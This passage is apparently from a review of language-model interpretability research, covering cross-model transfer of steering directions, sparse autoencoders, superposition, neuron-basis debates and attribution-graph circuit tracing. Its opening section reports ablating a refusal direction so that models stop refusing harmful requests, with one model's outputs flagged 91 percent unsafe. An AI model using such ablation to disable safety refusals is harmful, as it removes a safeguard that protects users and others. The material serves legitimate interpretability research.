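Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, carried out the broadest test so far, published in November 2026. They used 11 models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, which gives 110 pairs of a source and a target. They built three tools on each source:

- The *refusal direction* is the difference between the average activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests.
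- The *correctness direction* comes from 50 questions with known answers and selects the most likely answer to a multiple-choice question.
- The *sentiment probe* comes from 100 film reviews and classifies a review as positive or negative.

Only the first tool changes what a model does. The other two read its activations.

For each pair they fitted a linear map by least squares, with a small penalty on large weights, using prompts without labels. They reported what share of the effect of the target's own tool the imported tool achieved:

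recovery = (effect of imported tool − baseline) / (effect of target's own tool − baseline)

If a model normally refuses no harmless requests, refuses 80 percent with its own direction and 40 percent with an imported one, the recovery is 50 percent. The results depended greatly on which prompts they used to fit the map. ARC and TruthfulQA are two sets of multiple-choice questions:

| Map or control | Refusal, recovery | Correctness on ARC, recovery | Correctness on TruthfulQA, recovery | Sentiment, accuracy |
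|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map from 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus prompts like those the tool works on | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Map from school mathematics problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Random direction | 1% | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |
| Random direction from the source, sent through the map | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

The targets' own sentiment probes averaged 89.5 percent. A negative recovery means the tool did worse than the model's ordinary way of choosing an answer.

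The two random controls matter because an earlier study by Syed found that a direction mapped between model families changed behaviour, but random directions changed it about as much. Here, random directions had almost no effect on refusal. Differences in model size mattered little once the map had suitable data. For example, a direction from Llama 3.2 1B achieved 101 percent recovery in Llama 3.1 70B.

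Armstrong and colleagues explain the failures by what they call coverage. Suppose that a source model's activations have two numbers, one for the topic and one for harmfulness. If all the prompts used to fit the map are harmless, the second number never varies, and the map can't learn what it corresponds to in the target. With the penalty on large weights, it sends that number to zero, and a refusal direction of (0, 1) disappears. They proved that if the two models are linearly related on the relevant prompts, the angle θ between the imported direction and the target's own obeys

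sin θ ≤ κ √(1 − c²)

Here c is the share of the direction that the prompts cover, from 0 to 1, and κ depends on the pair of models. The refusal direction recovered an average of 99 percent of the effect when c was at least 0.95, and 4 percent when c was below 0.8. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, but without answers. The correctness tool takes a question together with an answer, so the map still lacked the kind of text it needed.

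Sixteen harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough to raise the recovery for refusal from 54 to 102 percent. Armstrong and colleagues take this as evidence that the models share a mechanism. The 102 percent is weaker evidence than it seems, because a least-squares map fitted on harmful and harmless prompts will tend to send the source's average for each group close to the target's average for the same group. This should happen with any source model that distinguishes the two groups, even if it makes no use of the difference. The 54 percent from ordinary questions is better evidence of a shared structure, because that map was not fitted on the two groups.

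Importing the refusal direction saves no work, because the same 32 prompts are enough to build one directly in the target model, with 97 percent recovery. Importing the sentiment probe is more useful. With 10 unlabelled reviews to improve the map, the imported probe was 9 points more accurate than a new one built from 10 labelled reviews.

Armstrong and colleagues also removed the refusal direction at every layer and measured how often the models still refused harmful requests. With a separate map for each layer, the imported directions did as well as the targets' own. The researchers had to leave Gemma 2 27B out of this test because all its responses were repetitive after they removed its own refusal direction. The intervention had appeared to work by both measures, since the model stopped refusing and Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, flagged 91 percent of its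 responses as unsafe.

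## Decomposition studies: splitting activations into features

To build a probe or a steering vector, a researcher must first name a concept and collect examples of it, so these tools can't find a concept that nobody thought to look for. Decomposition needs no such examples, because a program searches millions of unlabelled vectors for a set of directions and rebuilds each vector from only a few of them. Researchers then try to work out what each direction means. They first used decomposition on word vectors, where it separated the senses of ambiguous words.

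### The senses of "tie"

A static table has one vector for "tie", which must cover the necktie, the drawn match and the act of fastening. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues showed in 2018 that such a vector is close to a weighted sum of the vectors the senses would have if they were separate words:

v_tie ≈ a₁ v_necktie + a₂ v_draw + a₃ v_fasten

To test this, they created ambiguous words. They picked two unrelated words, replaced both with one invented word throughout the corpus, and retrained the vectors. The invented word's vector was close to the plane containing the two original vectors.

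Rare senses kept more weight than their share of occurrences because PMI takes a logarithm. Suppose one "tie" in ten means a necktie, and "silk" occurs near that sense at 150 times the chance rate and near the other senses at the chance rate. For "tie" as a whole, the ratio is 0.1 × 150 + 0.9 × 1 = 15.9. Its natural logarithm is 2.8, compared with 5.0 for the necktie sense alone. A sense with a tenth of the occurrences therefore keeps more than half of its association with "silk".

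Nobody knows the sense vectors in advance, so Arora and colleagues recovered them by sparse coding. They learned 2,000 directions for the whole vocabulary and wrote each word's vector as a weighted sum of only five. Without that limit, a vector of a few hundred numbers could be written as a weighted sum of the 2,000 directions in infinitely many ways. For "spring", the five directions lay near words for car suspension, flowers, creeks, climate and parts of the year. For "tie", they lay near words for clothing, sports leagues, drawn matches, electrical wiring and, by mistake, opera singers. The last one or two directions for a word were often wrong in this way.

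In 2015 Faruqui and colleagues used sparse coding to turn ordinary word vectors into longer ones that consist mostly of zeros. They showed people the words with the highest values in one dimension, along with one word that didn't belong. People picked out the odd word 57 percent of the time with the original vectors and 71 percent with the sparse ones. In 2021 Yun and colleagues were the first to apply sparse coding to a transformer, BERT, representing each activation as a combination of a few learned directions. One direction responded to "left" only where it meant leaving, and directions in deeper layers responded to patterns that span a whole sentence.

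In a transformer, the activation at "tie" in a sentence about a wedding suit should mainly represent the necktie sense of the word, along with whatever else the model has computed about the sentence by that point. The dictionary for activations therefore has to cover much more than word senses.

### Five features in two dimensions

A feature is a property that a model represents. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs more features than that. The superposition hypothesis is that models store the extra features along directions that are not quite perpendicular. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a toy network that stored five features in two neurons, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

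We can check how well this works. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.31, and all other pairs have a cosine of −0.81. To see which features are present, take the dot product of the stored vector with each of the five directions and count every score above 0.5:

| Features present | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
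| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The network identifies the features correctly in the first two rows. In the third, it misses both features that are present and detects one that isn't. Superposition is therefore useful only if features are rarely present together. If each of the five features is present 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, only 2 percent of the vectors that contain any feature contain more than one.

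Each of the two neurons in this network responds to all five features. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and for years treated them as the main sign of superposition. But *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. If one feature has the direction (1, 1) and another has (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, although the directions are perpendicular and nothing is compressed.

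### The sparse autoencoder

Classical sparse coding runs a separate search for every vector, which takes too long for billions of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that replaces the search with one matrix multiplication. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes its two steps. An encoder turns the activation h into a much longer list z, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. In the usual version:

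z = f(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

If h has 4,096 numbers, z might have 65,536. The function f turns negative numbers into zero, which leaves most of z empty. Each column of W_d is one direction in the dictionary, and the matching number in z is the amount of it to add. Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts only the SAE, to make this quantity small:

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ z_i

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second is a penalty on the entries of z, so a larger λ gives fewer nonzero entries and larger errors. The penalty also shrinks entries that should stay large, so newer designs drop it and keep only the k largest entries, or those above a learned threshold.

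The penalty favours directions that can describe the activations with a smaller sum of values, and these need not be the units the model computes with. Suppose that red has the direction (1, 0) and square has (0, 1), and that a red square gives the activation (1, 1). Using both entries gives a penalty proportional to 1 + 1 = 2, while a single "red square" entry with the direction (0.71, 0.71) gives one proportional to only 1.41. If red squares are common enough, training favours the combined entry even in a model that handles colour and shape separately.

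To label an entry, researchers collect the texts in which its value is highest and ask a language model what those texts have in common. To test the label, they give a second language model only the label and some new passages, and have it predict where the entry will be active. They can also add the entry's decoder direction to the activations and check whether the output changes in line with the label. Most labels are based on the strongest activations, so they can be wrong about the weaker and more common ones.

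### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic trained SAEs on a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. A human rater scored how well neurons and SAE features could be explained, on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0 and the median feature scored 12. That year, Cunningham and colleagues also found interpretable features in Pythia-70M, such as one for words beginning with "w".

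Within a year, researchers applied the method to commercial models. Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to 34 million entries on Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, and OpenAI trained one of 16 million on GPT-4 in June. According to Lee and colleagues, Claude's dictionary contained features for security vulnerabilities in code, sycophancy, deception and the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic amplified the bridge feature, the model mentioned the bridge in its answers to unrelated questions.

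Outsiders can't inspect those dictionaries freely, so most research uses open ones. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, is among the largest. It covers all sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and its networks have more than a trillion parameters in total. The Qwen team released Qwen-Scope in 2026 and presents it as a source of development tools. Labelling features has also become a research topic. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), for example, generates a feature's explanation from its vector.

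Larger dictionaries didn't remove the errors in the rebuilt activations. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) translated these errors into training compute. Replacing one layer's activations with the SAE's version usually made a model's predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. OpenAI's own estimate for GPT-4 was about a tenth. Bushnaq argued that the use of a linear scale for loss in papers had hidden this, because a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks no worse on that scale than one from 4.5 to 5.0.

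Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's work on GPT-4, mostly agreed but wanted a second criterion: whether people can explain exactly when a feature activates. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that nobody knew how to evaluate an SAE, but guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway.

### Random weights, second runs and plain probes

Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested the second yardstick in 2025. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Labels for the random models' features predicted new activations about as well as labels for the trained models' features.

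A model with random weights still receives different vectors for different tokens, and its layers distort these vectors without making "Tuesday" indistinguishable from "Wednesday". An SAE can therefore find a feature that is active only on "Tuesday", and that feature will get an accurate label. Heap and colleagues did find that trained models had more features that respond to a range of tokens. Defenders of SAEs can reasonably blame the label score rather than the SAEs. Even so, an accurate label doesn't show that the model computes anything with the feature, just as a probe's success doesn't show this when static word vectors give the same result.

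If a dictionary lists the model's real features, training it twice should give roughly the same list. Paulo and Belrose tested this in 2025 on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random numbers from which training starts. In dictionaries with 131,000 entries, only 30 percent of the features were shared between runs. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but not a complete list of what the model uses. An explanation more favorable to the method is that the model may have so many features that each run finds a different sample. If so, a feature's absence from one dictionary is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

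*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with three partly random versions. One kept the decoder's directions fixed at random values during training, another did the same with the encoder, and a third let the decoder's directions move only slightly from their random starting points. Classifiers trained on the five most useful features for each task did only 3 to 8 percent worse with the two fixed versions than with fully trained SAEs. The activations those two versions reconstructed also harmed the language model's predictions only modestly more. The third version reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary SAEs, and sometimes better.

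This is more damaging than the result from random models, because here the language model is trained and the dictionary mostly isn't. SAEs may still learn something, since the encoder can learn when to use each direction even with the decoder fixed, and small movements of thousands of directions may add up. But good scores on these benchmarks aren't evidence that an SAE has found the model's own units.

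For practical use, the main alternative to a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a linear probe. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared the two in 2025 on 113 classification tasks. They included conditions where a short list of meaningful features should help most, such as few training examples, wrong labels or test data that differ from the training data. In each case they used a validation set to choose the best method, once from ordinary classifiers only and once with SAE-based ones added. Adding the SAE-based classifiers did not improve results overall.

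Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similar result in March 2025 when it tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on new kinds of requests, and classifiers built on SAE features did worse. Training the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap. The team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority, although it released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later. Together with SAEs' poor results on AxBench, this made complaints about them so familiar that they appeared in a rap verse mocking interpretability research. *Methodological disaster zone* annotates the verse, including its jibe that training an SAE is more art than science.

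Peng, Movva and colleagues gave the best reply to these comparisons in 2025, arguing that SAEs are for discovering unknown concepts, while probes are better for acting on known ones. Every task on which probes won came with labelled examples, so the comparisons didn't test discovery, the main appeal of decomposition. Discovery is also harder to score, because someone has to confirm that a surprising feature is real.

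### Back to single neurons

SAEs are worth using only if the model's own neurons can't be interpreted, and in 2026 several groups questioned whether that is true. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons explain a model's behaviour as sparsely as SAE features do. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studied transcoders, relatives of the SAE that predict an MLP's output from its input, and found that many of their features were "neurons in disguise".

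In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the classic evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape that both share.

Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer made sense. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99 to 100 percent of them easily interpretable. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also interpretable. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as all cars, and did not combine unrelated concepts.

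Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures in language models to "recursive generalization". A neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who sees only the finished neuron would think it responds to unrelated things.

For Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job and 7 percent have two related ones, while 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. The word "poles" refers to how neurons work in recent models. A neuron multiplies two numbers, both computed from the running vector x:

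a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

The neuron's activation a is SiLU(g · x) times u · x, and the neuron adds a times a fixed vector w to the residual stream. SiLU leaves positive numbers almost unchanged and reduces negative ones to nearly zero, so the first factor works like a gate. If g · x is 2 and u · x is 3, a is 5.3. If u · x is −3 instead, a is −5.3, and the neuron adds the opposite vector. Positive and negative activations can have different meanings, and older studies that treated them as one made each neuron's behavior look less consistent than it is.

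These percentages come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that they depend on the activation threshold and on what counts as a single job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether that is one job or several is partly subjective.

### Three tests on 35 billion parameters

On November 10, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

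The first test asked how many neurons matter at once. On each forward pass, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations to zero, and the model's loss rose by 2.9 percent. Bushnaq's conversion to compute applies here too. If loss falls with roughly the 0.05 power of training compute, as an early and widely used estimate has it, a rise of 2.9 percent is like losing over 40 percent of the compute. That is a real cost, but smaller than the 90 percent for GPT-4's SAE, even though the SAE replaced activations at only one layer. (The models differ, so the comparison is loose.)

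For the second test, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped its activations by these connections into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all the effect. One neuron is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

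In the third test, AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a short description of it. Given only the description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. It could also simulate strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values in place of a deleted neuron repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

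The 95 percent is the least impressive of these figures, because a passage about Colorado is easy to tell from random text. Comparing it with passages about Utah would test whether the description is precise. The simulation is a better test because it measures an effect on the model. It covers only the range in which neurons are strongly active, but Tigges and colleagues find that most of a neuron's influence lies there, in roughly the top and bottom 3 percent of its values.

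Cammarata, Tigges and their co-authors work for Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability, so they gain if customers believe that models are readable. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying the company, and a companion article, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. On the other hand, the new position contradicts Goodfire's earlier claim, in *understanding and steering llama 3*, that SAEs are the most successful tools of their kind.

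Support has also come from outside the company. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what neurons add to the residual stream, whereas earlier work looked mainly at what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about who wrote a Gospel. In both cases it promotes "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. An automated description based on the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention John. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

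*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons thus share the main weakness of SAEs for known concepts, but unlike SAEs they need no extra training.

### The critics

Researchers' first reactions to Cammarata's essay ranged from enthusiasm to dismissal. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes three sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01 percent of top models' inner workings. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata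 conceded that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

The most detailed check so far concerns sparsity. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed 23 open models the same 2.9 percent rise in loss and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose in every family of ordinary, non-expert models:

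| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Goodfire's figure also understates how many neurons the model needs, because it excludes the shared expert in each layer, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left intact. Counting the shared experts' neurons raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8 percent to about 18 percent. If all active neurons are selected by the same criterion, the model needs 12 percent.

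The router may also make the neurons look more selective than they are. If an expert receives only similar tokens, its neurons will seem to respond to few things. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped similar tokens without using the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Nobody has yet run this check on the model Goodfire used, where the router depends less on which token it receives.

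These results are compatible with the claim that single neurons are readable, since a neuron can have one clear function even if 286,000 of them are needed for a single token. But the results undermine the hope that readable neurons make the model easy to understand, because a person can't read that many descriptions to explain one token.

The tests may also have been too easy. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the results are based on and suggests testing on jailbreaks, system prompts, gibberish and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. Safety researchers care most about unusual inputs, and for those inputs a description of a neuron is useful only if it reveals more than reading the prompt would.

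### What would decide the question

The two accounts may partly be about different vectors. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that the residual stream is compressed and the MLP neurons are not, because interference in both places would create too much noise. The sizes in Qwen3-8B make this plausible. It has 36 layers of 12,288 neurons, or 442,368 in all, and they all write into a stream of only 4,096 dimensions. The neurons' output vectors can't all be perpendicular, so if most of them carry different concepts, those concepts must overlap in the stream. A researcher could then read the neurons directly but still need an SAE for the stream.

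The accounts imply different things about the neurons in small models. Under superposition, a language model with too few neurons should combine unrelated concepts in the same neuron. If Cammarata is right, its neurons should instead cover broader concepts, as neurons in the image networks did. Researchers could test this by training language models that differ only in the number of neurons and having people rate the neurons without knowing which model they come from.

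A more direct test of superposition would be to look for later components that use a feature stored across several neurons. In the example that introduced the idea, InceptionV1 seemed to store a car feature across several dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads this combination, and knows of no second published case. It would be strong evidence against the essay if researchers found several clear cases in language models where a later component depends on a concept that no individual neuron represents.

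Whichever account is right, an engineer choosing a tool needs to compare descriptions of neurons, SAE features and random directions from the same layer. These descriptions all need to be tested on the same texts, including near misses, weak activations and the difficult inputs that testingthewaters lists. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to check the 90 percent estimate, which would cover part of this comparison.

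## Circuit studies: tracing how an answer is computed

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A linear probe might well find "Texas" in the model's activations, but that wouldn't show whether the model used Texas to reach the answer. It could have memorized the answer from a similar sentence in its training text. This question can't arise for word2vec, which looks up a word's vector in a table and does no further computation. A complete list of the neurons or features active on the prompt wouldn't settle the question either, because it doesn't show which of them caused the others. To find out, researchers look for a circuit, the parts of a model and the connections between them that produce a particular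 behaviour.

### Copying one activation across

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in one detail. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use pairs like this one:

- Clean: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- Corrupted: "When Mary and John went to the store, Paul gave a drink to"

The clean prompt should continue with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt John no longer gives the drink, so the model has little reason to prefer "Mary" to "John". The procedure has four steps:

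1. Run the model on both prompts and save the output of every part.
2. In each run, subtract the model's score for "John" from its score for "Mary". Suppose the difference is 4 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but replace the output of one attention head with its output from the corrupted run.
4. Measure the difference again. If it falls from 4 to 1, replacing that one output has removed three quarters of the model's preference for "Mary".

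The prompts must have the same number of tokens so that their positions match. Patching a part changes nothing if its output is the same for both prompts, so the method misses such parts even when the task needs them, as it may need those that process grammar.

A large patching effect shows that a component influences the answer, but not how. The head in this example might detect that "John" occurs twice, pass on a signal that an earlier head computed, or lower the score of any repeated name. Patching would reduce the difference in all three cases. To tell them apart, a researcher must find out where the head attends, what information it takes from there and which later parts use its output. Wang and colleagues did this for GPT-2 Small in 2023, in one of the first studies to reverse-engineer a behaviour almost completely. The place where patching has the largest effect also isn't reliably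 the best place to edit a model, according to evidence cited in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026).

Each patch requires its own run of the model. Rai and colleagues count 32,491 connections between the parts of GPT-2 Small and roughly a million in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Researchers therefore usually estimate the effects from gradients. A gradient measures how quickly the score difference changes when an activation changes slightly:

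effect ≈ (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient

A single backward pass gives the gradients for all parts. The estimate can be poor when the response isn't linear, so a common version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs.

### A replacement made of features

Attention heads and whole MLPs each do many unrelated things, which makes circuits built from them hard to read. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which are built from features instead. Each graph shows how features influence each other and the output on one prompt.

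The features come from transcoders. Because a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, it can replace the MLP in the computation. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a_k = f(W_k x_k)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ D_kℓ a_k, summed over layers k ≤ ℓ

Here x_k is the residual stream at layer k, a_k holds the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ. W_k and D_kℓ are learned matrices, and f sets every value below a learned threshold to zero.

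For the prompt under study, Ameisen and colleagues then keep the attention weights fixed at the values from the original run. They also add an error term wherever the prediction differs from the real MLP output. The total input to a feature is now a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. If two features are at the same position and only the residual stream connects them, the link from one to the other is

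link = a (d · e)

where a is the first feature's activation, d is the vector it adds to the stream, and e is the vector that the second feature uses to detect its input. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a d of (3, 1), and a "say Austin" feature has an e of (1, −1). The dot product is 2 and the link is 4. Between different positions, the fixed attention heads carry the contribution.

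The link between two features contains a dot product of two fixed vectors, as in skip-gram, so these products can be put in a table without running any prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tried to read the model's wiring from such a table, but many of the largest products connected features that are never active together and so never affect each other. Weighting each product by how strongly the two features are active together, much as GloVe relies on co-occurrence counts, removed many of these meaningless connections. The weighting also hides cases where one feature regularly suppresses another, because such a pair is rarely active together. Most of the work therefore uses a separate graph for each prompt.

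Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. A program keeps the links that most influence the output, which typically removes 90 percent of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20 percent. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate features that promote naming a capital. Both sets then activate features that promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut operating alongside these two steps.

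The graph describes the replacement, so they tested its predictions on Haiku itself:

| Change to the activations | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names another state's capital |
| Suppress "capital" | "say a capital" weakens and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model's answer is no longer a capital |
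| Suppress "Texas" and activate "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The "California" features came from the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Swapping in these features provides the strongest evidence, because the model then outputs the capital of whichever state the researchers put in. The swap resembles adding the MLP output that turned "China" into "Beijing" in GPT-2, but here the researchers change an intermediate step and the model computes the answer from it.

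The effects on other features are weaker evidence than the changed answers. Lindsey and colleagues hold the activations before a chosen layer at their altered values, so some effects in those earlier layers match the graph automatically. They also suppress features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value, which is a much stronger change than setting them to zero.

### Why addition takes several steps

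Arithmetic shows why a model needs intermediate steps at all. When a feature first combines two numbers, its input is a contribution from the first plus a contribution from the second. Write F(a, b) for this total. Then

F(1, 4) + F(2, 3) = F(1, 3) + F(2, 4)

because the same four contributions appear on both sides. If a feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. No feature can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step. Adding separate contributions is also what produces the parallelograms in word vectors, but it isn't enough for arithmetic.

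Ameisen and colleagues found that when Haiku adds 36 and 59, some intermediate features respond to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. These features lead to an answer ending in 5, while a separate route estimates that the sum is about 92. Together the two routes give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. When they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, although the same logic would suggest 92. The graph correctly showed which route would fail, but not the exact wrong answer.

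### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues chose these examples because the method worked on them. They estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases their explanations covered only a small fraction of what the model did.

On its own prompt, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the model because the error terms supply whatever the transcoders miss, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes. The match is therefore not evidence of accuracy. A harder test leaves out the error terms and lets attention run normally. In this test, the best replacement for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on only 50 percent of prompts. The prompts were fairly difficult, since Ameisen and colleagues left out tokens that the original predicted with high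 confidence. Barez and colleagues still give the 50 percent figure in November 2026. For Haiku, the normalized error in the predicted MLP outputs was 21.7 percent, nearly twice the 11.5 percent for the research model.

The links in a graph predict real effects moderately well. Ameisen and colleagues deleted features and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another and the measured effect. When they made the same changes in the replacement model and the original, the results one layer later were similar in direction (a cosine of about 0.8), but the differences grew with every further layer, so long chains of reasoning are the least reliable part of a graph.

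Fixing the attention weights also means that the graph can't explain why the model attends to a particular word. Take the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed the earlier "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces Haiku's answer, B, to the letter B in the list of options and to a feature active on the text after that letter, but it doesn't show how the model recognized the right year.

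The method did worst on a request for malware in scrambled spelling, which Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. A transcoder trained on ordinary text probably handles unusual inputs like this one badly.

### Cost and later improvements

Circuit tracing has become much easier to use. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a free library that produces attribution graphs for popular open models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100 processors. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups related features automatically, which saves some manual work.

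It is harder to tell how much accuracy has improved. *CLT-Forge* reports a replacement score of about 0.8, meaning that about 80 percent of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt's tokens and the rest to error terms. An example graph from Ameisen and colleagues scored 0.61, but for a different model and prompt. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) built replacements for models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the replacement for the smallest model chose the same token as the original 98.7 percent of the time. That study used only prompts about an AI agent's memory, so the result isn't comparable with the 50 percent on varied text. Such a figure is also informative only for a replacement without error terms, because error terms automatically make the replacement's output match the original's.

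Researchers also disagree about which type of transcoder to use. The cross-layer version gives simpler graphs. For one analogy about capitals, it reduced the average path from 3.7 links to 2.3, mostly by merging a chain of similar "Copenhagen" features into one step. If the model uses the whole chain, the shorter graph misrepresents the model's computation. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that in two open cross-layer transcoders, the features that contributed most to later layers were the least similar to any neuron in the model. The paper treats this as preliminary evidence that the links across layers don't reflect the model's own computation.

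Graphs can also be built from neurons, without a transcoder. The same paper kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and trained a small linear correction. This replacement matched the original model's predictions more closely than transcoders did, but graphs made from neurons had lower replacement scores than graphs made from Google's Gemma Scope transcoders.

### The same task in other words

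An attribution graph covers one prompt. To find a circuit for a whole task, researchers usually average the effects of each connection over hundreds of prompts and keep the strongest. They then patch everything outside the circuit with activations from corrupted prompts and measure its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline)

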